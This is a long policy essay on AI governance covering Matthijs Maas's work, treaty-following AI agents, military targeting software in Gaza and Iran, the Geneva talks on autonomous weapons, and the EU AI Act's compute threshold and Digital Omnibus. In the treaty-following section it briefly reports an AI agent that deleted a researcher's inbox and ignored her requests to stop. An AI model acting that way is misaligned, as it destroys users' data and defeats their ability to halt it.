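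He was also doubtful about displacement. He thought AI might help to enforce compliance, but saw slim prospects for a wider shift to "automated international law". Maas (2021), in *AI, Governance Displacement, and the (De)Fragmentation of International Law*, then distinguished three meanings of automation. AI could help to write rules and arbitrate disputes, it could monitor and enforce existing rules, or states could build controls into the technology itself so that a forbidden act becomes impossible. A program that looks for missile launchers in satellite photographs is an example of monitoring, and states still decide what to do about the launchers it finds. A weapon that cannot fire at a hospital would have a built-in control.

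### From the machine to what people do with it

Maas developed these ideas in a doctoral dissertation, which he submitted in 2020, and then in a book that Oxford University Press published in September 2025. According to his summary, *‘Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change’ (PhD dissertation)*, the dissertation distinguished three kinds of change that AI governance has to cope with: changes in AI's capabilities and uses, changes that AI causes in international law, and changes in the network of international institutions. The book keeps this structure. LawAI, the institute where Maas now works, warns in its summary, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, that many approaches to governing AI will be too static unless they adapt to all three.

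In his 2019 papers, Maas started from new military capabilities and asked how they would disrupt the law. His book puts more weight on what should trigger regulation. Rayón-Viña (2026), in *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance*, describes this as a shift from regulating the artefact to regulating sociotechnical change, meaning the changes in behaviour, relationships and power that a technology makes possible. Maas divides AI into four layers: computational techniques, the capabilities they produce, the applications of those capabilities, and the effects on society.

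Targeting software can be described at each layer. The technique might be a language model, the capability is sorting intelligence reports, and the application is proposing targets. The effect is that a military can attack many more places in a day, with less time to examine each one. A rule about the minimum checks before a strike would cover both this software and a program that did the same work by another method, which a rule about language models would miss.

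This is close to Bennett Moses's advice to draft at the highest level of purpose that still works in practice. She also argued in 2013 that "technology" was a poor target for regulation. In *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, a joking interview with himself, Maas also criticizes the word, calling it the most misused in technology law.

Maas then sorts the reasons for regulating into six kinds: ethical challenges, security threats, physical safety risks, structural changes, common benefits and disruption of governance itself. A regulator would first decide which of these a case involves and then choose a legal instrument to suit it. Maas also doubts that one large international body will govern AI. He expects many overlapping institutions, which he thinks cope better with fast change because they can try different responses.

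Rayón-Viña admires the framework but doubts that many governments could use it. It requires analytical skill and coordination between departments that many public administrations lack, especially when they are short of specialists and under political pressure. Maas proposes relying on networks of recognised experts who can advise officials. She objects that he does not explain in detail how to build that capacity, or who would pay for it and oversee it.

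Her other main criticism is that he says little about who gains and who loses from each reform. Some states and companies benefit when AI is opaque or changes faster than the rules, and the book doesn't explain in much detail why they would accept limits voluntarily. This criticism is the more serious one, because training and money can reduce a shortage of experts, but better analysis of a problem won't persuade a state that profits from it. Maas had recognised in 2019 that powerful states might lose interest in treaties, so it is more surprising that the book treats the conflict of interests as a side issue.

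### Treaties for AI agents to follow

Three months after the book came out, Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi published a proposal that sounds like the automated international law he had doubted. In *Treaty-Following AI* (2025), they suggest that states could deploy AI agents designed to follow instructions loyally unless doing so would break a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would reason about whether its goal and next step were compatible with the treaty's text, and refuse if either was not. The agents might do military, intelligence or economic work. States would still negotiate the treaty themselves. The paper argues that international law should treat an agent's acts as those of the state that deployed it.

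The proposal is more hopeful than the 2019 paper but does not contradict it, since Maas had already allowed that AI might help with compliance. The proposal sets out in detail how it could. He still does not want to automate international law in general. In the self-interview, he would automate only the parts that nobody contests, or those that do not force states to reveal secrets and that false data cannot easily corrupt.

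Treaty-following agents are supposed to ease the problem of secrecy. A state that wants to know whether a rival is using AI lawfully may need to inspect the rival's operations, which the rival will resist. If both sides could trust the agents to refuse unlawful orders, they would need to inspect each other less. But each side would still have to check that the other had deployed such agents and had not kept different ones for unlawful work.

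The proposal also depends on agents interpreting treaties well. *Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies a technical gap in the proposal's assumption that an AI can reflect on a legal question and decide to refuse. The think tank CNAS (2026) gives a small example of an agent disregarding its limits. A Meta safety researcher's agent rapidly deleted her inbox and ignored her requests to stop.

Even a reliable agent would face the problem of open texture. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter reads a treaty's words in their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. An agent could apply that method to a weapon the drafters never imagined, but two states might have good arguments for different answers. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that a treaty could set its own rules of interpretation and create a body to settle disputes. That would help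 if the states agreed to it. Maas and Olasunkanmi accept that it is difficult to make states more willing to trust one another, and instead try to give them better ways to make commitments. Their paper is therefore more relevant to Maas's technical reasons for pessimism in 2019 than to his political ones.

### Targeting software in recent wars

The wars since 2019 test his warning that rules about LAWS might miss important military uses of AI. cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* reports that Israel has used several AI systems to find and attack targets in Gaza, including Habsora, Lavender and Where's Daddy. Citing investigative reporting, it adds that Habsora recommended sites to bomb, including the homes of junior operatives, in greater numbers than human analysts could.

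Lavender covered people rather than buildings. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* reported, from interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The Israeli military disputed this account, describing Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and saying that analysts had to examine each target independently.

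On either account a human made the decision, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, and a ban on weapons that act without further human action would not have applied to it. A rule requiring "meaningful human control" might have applied, depending on whether a 20-second check counts as meaningful. Maas's warning therefore applies more strongly to a rule based on the definition of LAWS than to one based on the quality of human judgement. But negotiators would have to extend the second kind of rule to software that only recommends targets, and define an adequate check.

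American forces have used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, in a similar way. *Newsweek* reported in November 2026 that Maven had helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but many people work at the same time, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on a particular strike.

One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so the cause is still uncertain. But if a human approved the strike, a ban on LAWS would not have applied, whatever the software contributed.

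Others have reached Maas's view from this newer evidence. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the most urgent issue is the spread of modern AI into many more military operations, not autonomy as such. CNAS expects that humans will be unable to supervise everything military AI does and will have to trust it. But *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) notes that supporters of these systems expect them to make attacks more accurate and improve compliance with the law of armed conflict. If they are right, an outright ban on targeting software would be over-inclusive.

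A rule on autonomous weapons could still be useful. Activists say that armed drones have already chosen and struck targets on their own in a few conflicts, though not yet on a large scale. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that existing frameworks do not distinguish older autonomous weapons from those that use modern AI, and proposes a definition based on how the newer ones behave. This follows Bennett Moses's advice to define things by function. A treaty using such a definition would still need to specify whether software that only advises a human is part of a weapon.

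### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to work out elements of a possible instrument in time for a review conference in November 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

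The conference did not produce one. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. The members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and did not commit to making it binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but acknowledged that people could view it positively or negatively.

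The convention makes decisions by consensus, so any one member can block an agreement. Activists at the conference said that most countries supported work towards a new treaty. But Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, and activists accused the United States as well of opposing stronger language. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, explained the result by saying that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. This is the race metaphor again, and it is a poor explanation here because faster diplomats would still have needed both countries to agree.

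The talks therefore support Maas's companion paper more than his warning about LAWS rules. States have not yet made a rule for technology to bypass, because powerful states are unwilling to limit weapons they want to develop, roughly as he predicted. His first paper is still relevant to what the negotiators should write, because an accord in 2028 that covered only LAWS would leave out much of the AI that armies already use.

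Broadening the subject has not solved the problem of getting states to consent either. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) cover military AI in general and produce only non-binding declarations. Even so, the United States and China refused to sign the one from the February 2026 summit in Spain, according to ECDPM's *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*.

Supporters of a LAWS treaty could leave the consensus forum and negotiate among themselves. Governments did this to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China did not join either treaty. Supporters would have more freedom to cover targeting software and include a procedure for revising the rules, but the treaty would probably start without the main military powers.

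## AI rules built to be updated, 2021 to 2026

A procedure for revising rules helps only if someone uses it well. Two older regimes, one for exports of powerful computers and one for chemical weapons, had such procedures, and enough time has passed to see how governments used them.

### Supercomputers and nerve agents

In the early 1990s American exporters needed a licence to sell a supercomputer to many countries. The government defined a supercomputer by its speed, with a threshold that started at 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Maas, on his blog criticalmaas, dates that first threshold to 1991, whereas McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006) dates it to 1992. In February 1994 a Commerce Department rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), raised the threshold to 1,500 MTOPS. By January 2001 it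 was 85,000 MTOPS for countries such as China and Russia, after what the Bureau's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) described as the President's sixth revision. Maas also counts six revisions.

The export threshold had to rise, because under the original figure exporters would have needed licences for office computers. McLoughlin and Fergusson, writing for Congress, put new desktop computers in 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, thirty to sixty times the original definition of a supercomputer.

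But officials did not always have good reasons for a new figure. In January 2002 the President announced a rise to 190,000, which began with a letter from an industry coalition. His report to Congress named ten companies that would soon sell machines at that level. Congress's audit office, the GAO, contacted the companies and found that only one did. Its report, *Export Controls* (2002), also found little analysis of what foreign militaries might do with the machines.

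The unit caused more trouble than the threshold. MTOPS measured one machine at a time, but a buyer could link many small machines that needed no licence, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) judged the controls ineffective for that reason. Defense Department analysts partly disagreed, concluding in 2001 that a linked cluster did not match a purpose-built supercomputer. The formula also failed to separate cheap commodity processors from the specialised machines that mattered most for national security. A study for the government called MTOPS a poor benchmark in 1995, but American regulators took eleven years to replace it, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). Presidents had already changed the threshold seven times in about eight years. The bureau also admitted that a figure of 500 MTOPS elsewhere in the regulations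 had been "repeatedly overlooked" as the main threshold rose.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and keeps a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Because this definition does not rely on a number or a list, it covers chemicals that appear on none of the treaty's lists, as *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains on the website of the OPCW, which implements the treaty. The lists tell states which chemicals they must declare and open to inspection.

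In March 2018, attackers in England used Novichok, a Soviet-era nerve agent, against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal. The treaty already banned Novichok as a weapon, but Novichok was not on its lists.

Adding it by ordinary amendment would have required a special conference at which no state voted against the change, and then ratification by every state that had voted in favour. Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention provides a simpler route for the chemical lists. If the treaty's executive council recommends a change and no member objects within 90 days, it is adopted. If a member objects, the full conference of members decides, by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. An adopted change binds every member after 180 days, without ratification.

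The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed the addition in October 2018. According to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, Russia objected at first but dropped its opposition once the others accepted a Russian proposal to list further chemicals. OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) records that the members adopted both changes by consensus on 27 November 2019. They took effect the following June, just under twenty months after the first proposal. That would be slow for software, but the ban on using Novichok as a weapon applied throughout. In Maas's terms, the treaty has a resilient definition and an adaptive list, and the definition still applies when the list is out of date.

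### The "future-proof" proposal and ChatGPT

The European Commission described its April 2021 proposal for an AI Act as "comprehensive and future-proof in its fundamental regulatory choices". The proposal sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and put strict duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as those that mark exams or assess job applicants. Most other systems faced light duties or none. The definition of AI was broad, and in the final Act it covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

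This was close to the standard advice to regulate functions rather than techniques, but it failed within two years. The drafters had assumed that each system had an intended purpose, which a regulator could look up and classify. A large language model has no particular purpose, since the same model can write a poem, rank job applicants or explain a chemical synthesis. "Intended purpose" became ambiguous, much as "mother" had after IVF. The drafters could have foreseen this more easily than a lawmaker in 1800 could have foreseen IVF, because OpenAI had released GPT-3 almost a year before the proposal.

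ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made the gap obvious. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) records that the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, added a chapter on general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy resisted strict tiers for these models, arguing that the Act should regulate applications of AI, not the technology itself. The compromise requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, summarise its training data and follow copyright law. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

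Ojanen's *Technology neutrality as a way to future proof regulation* (2025) examined how institutions, companies and campaigners used the terms "technology neutral" and "future-proof" in nine policy documents, including the final Act. EU institutions tended to treat the two as nearly the same thing, but Ojanen concluded that they can conflict. The new chapter departs from neutrality by putting special duties on one family of technology, but it also extends the Act to models that the 2021 text had missed.

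The study used policy documents, which show what people argued for, and most of the Act did not yet apply in 2025, so it could not measure how well the Act has lasted. The study's central claim still holds up, because without the chapter, the Act would have had no duties aimed at the developers of the most important AI products on the market when it came into force in August 2024. Technology-specific drafting made this law wider, although people usually criticise it for making laws too narrow.

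### The 10^25 presumption

Lawmakers then needed a way to tell which models posed systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetical steps). This compute threshold is easy to check, and a developer can estimate a model's total before training starts.

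A provider whose model is above the threshold may try to rebut the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, as *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as test results, the number of users and access to tools. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission would do this by delegated act, a measure that changes non-essential parts of a law without a full legislative procedure, though the Parliament or the Council can block it.

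The threshold may need to be amended as training methods improve. Suppose that a worrying capability takes just over 10^25 operations to train today, and that better methods cut the requirement to a third each year. After two years, it would take 10^25 ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10^24. A developer could then build a model with the same capability at about a ninth of the threshold, and the presumption would not apply. To keep covering models with that capability, the Commission would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year.

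A threefold annual fall is a realistic round number. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated, from language models released between 2012 and 2023, that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. The estimate was uncertain, with a range of roughly five to fourteen months, but even the slowest rate in that range would lower the requirement to about 3 × 10^24 after two years.

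Developers can also use more computation when a model runs, by letting it reason at length or try a problem several times. Article 51 counts only the computation used in training. If longer reasoning improves the later model as much as three times the training would have, its developer needs only about 3.7 × 10^23 training operations to match the original, or one twenty-seventh of the threshold. This factor of three is only an illustration, and the real gain varies a lot between tasks. The supercomputer rules had a similar loophole, since buyers could get extra power from linked machines that the measure did not count.

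European governments have mostly had the opposite worry, that the threshold covers too many models. In July 2025, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). As developers buy more chips, more models cross a fixed threshold, including models well behind the leading ones. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross it within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

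The threshold is becoming both over-inclusive and under-inclusive, and no single number fixes both faults. Raising it would free ordinary large models from duties that may be unnecessary for them, but it would also exempt more of the efficient models.

How much the second fault matters depends on what the threshold is for. The European Commission has said it should single out the most advanced models as the state of the art evolves. On that view, it should no longer cover a model that only matches the leaders of two years ago. But if the aim is to catch models that could help cause a disaster, the threshold should still cover that model, because instructions for making a nerve agent do not become safer when a better model exists. The Act's text supports both readings, since it refers to "systemic risk" and to the "state of the art".

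The Commission has been slow to use its power. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note made reviewing the threshold one of the Commission's priorities for 2026 but gave low priority to further work on the criteria for systemic risk. According to Bertuzzi, in April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had asked for one. The Commission's online text of Article 51 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

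The delay has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The Commission's power to designate models could make up for a badly chosen compute threshold, somewhat as the definition in the Chemical Weapons Convention makes up for an incomplete list of chemicals. But that definition covered Novichok automatically, whereas a provider whose model falls below the threshold generally has no systemic-risk duties until the Commission notices the model, gathers evidence and designates it.

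### Who should be able to start a revision

The Amsterdam law professor Thibault Schrepel argues that this kind of inaction is built into European digital law. His paper *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025) assesses eight EU digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024 against fourteen criteria of adaptivity. About three-quarters require somebody to collect data on their effects. Only the Digital Services Act requires real-time monitoring, and only of very large platforms. Two laws require reports that a computer can process. Six qualify their reviews with phrases such as "where appropriate", and under all eight only the Commission can start a revision.

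The AI Act does better than most on this scale. The Commission must review the Act's lists of banned and high-risk uses every year and its governance system every four years. But the Commission decides whether to act on a review, and Schrepel thinks even an annual cycle is too slow when AI capabilities can change in weeks.

He proposes four changes:

- Lawmakers would write modular rules, with rights and liability in the main statute and technical details, such as compute limits, in instruments that officials can revise quickly.
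- Regulators would monitor AI models continuously, through incident reports and performance data in machine-readable form.
- National authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups could each trigger a review when some measure crossed a threshold set in advance.
- Coordinating bodies would share what they learned across fields such as data protection, competition and product safety.

Schrepel coded what the laws contain, so his results do not show that laws with more of these features adapt better in practice. The compute threshold gives some reason to doubt that they do. It is already modular, and Article 51 already requires the Commission to revise it when necessary, yet it has not changed. Schrepel is also too harsh when he writes that the Commission can add uses to the high-risk list but not remove them. Article 7 of the Act allows removal if a use no longer poses a significant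 risk and removing it would not reduce overall protection.

His third proposal responds most directly to the Commission's inaction, because it would end the Commission's monopoly on starting a review. It would also reduce legal certainty, a drawback he does not discuss. Training a large model takes months and is very expensive. A developer who plans a run of 8 × 10^24 operations, just under today's threshold, needs to know whether that threshold will still apply when the run ends. If a dozen bodies could reopen the question, the developer might have to prepare for duties that never take effect. Companies would also learn to use the triggers, as American computer makers did when they wrote to the government in 2001. A notice period would help, such as the 180 days the Chemical Weapons Convention gives states to prepare, but it would also leave the old rule in force for longer.

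Ojanen's concern about democratic control is in tension with Schrepel's first proposal. Moving a compute limit changes which companies carry heavy duties and how much risk the public bears, yet the Commission can do it without a full parliamentary debate. The Act also leaves the detailed meaning of its high-risk requirements largely to technical standards from CEN and CENELEC, private bodies in which industry has strong influence. Ojanen cites the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who has argued that lawmakers should sometimes prefer technology-specific statutes because they go out of date, which returns the question to parliament. An expiry date would have the same effect, which is attractive if parliaments can act in time.

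### The Digital Omnibus

In 2026 the European Parliament and the Council amended the AI Act fairly quickly. The Commission proposed the amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025. The Parliament adopted them in June 2026, and they came into force on 27 July, just over eight months after the proposal. The EU needed full legislation because delegated acts, the quicker procedure, cannot extend the Act's list of banned practices or postpone the dates on which its duties begin. The full process still took less time than the Commission had spent considering whether to change one number by delegated act.

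One amendment bans "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. *The National Law Review* reported in July that the ban applies from 2 December 2026. Lawmakers were adapting the rules to a harmful use of AI, but one they could have foreseen. An app called DeepNude had offered nudification in 2019, two years before the Commission's proposal, and better image generators then made the abuse much easier and more common.

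The delay is harder to classify. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 but will now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices will follow on 2 August 2028, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, which gives both dates. The official reason is that technical standards and other support should be in place before enforcement begins, as Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* explains.

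The Act's design caused this problem. Lawmakers had kept the requirements general so that standards could supply the detail and change with the technology. When the standards were late, companies had little guidance on how to meet the requirements. The Commission first proposed to start the duties once the standards were ready, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. The final law made those the fixed start dates. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the duties will not start sooner if the standards are ready early.

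None of this means that AI had made the high-risk duties less suitable. The delay postponed the protection they offered without changing their purpose, which looks more like retreat than adaptation. Supporters of the Omnibus also cited lower burdens and Europe's competitiveness, aims that have little to do with whether a standard is ready. This fits Maas's idea of indirect disruption, because the rules were still clear but the race to build AI had changed how much regulation European governments wanted.

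Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the retreat did not go far enough. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because the EU only gave itself more time. Her description of the delay is fair even if one wants strict rules, since postponing a duty does not improve it.

Another amendment could be an adaptation of the Act or a retreat from it. It requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by August 2027 that identify where AI in certain regulated products can be exempt from parts of the Act because other EU safety laws already protect people at least as well. These exemptions would remove duplicate requirements. They must not lower the overall level of protection, but the Commission will judge whether they do, under the same industry pressure that helped produce the delay.

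The two parts of the Omnibus also have different timelines. Lawmakers added the nudification ban and applied it within about four months of the law's entry into force. The Commission first proposed the high-risk duties in April 2021, but they will not bind anyone until December 2027, more than six and a half years later. A company that sells exam-marking software then will have to follow requirements that the Commission outlined before ChatGPT existed.
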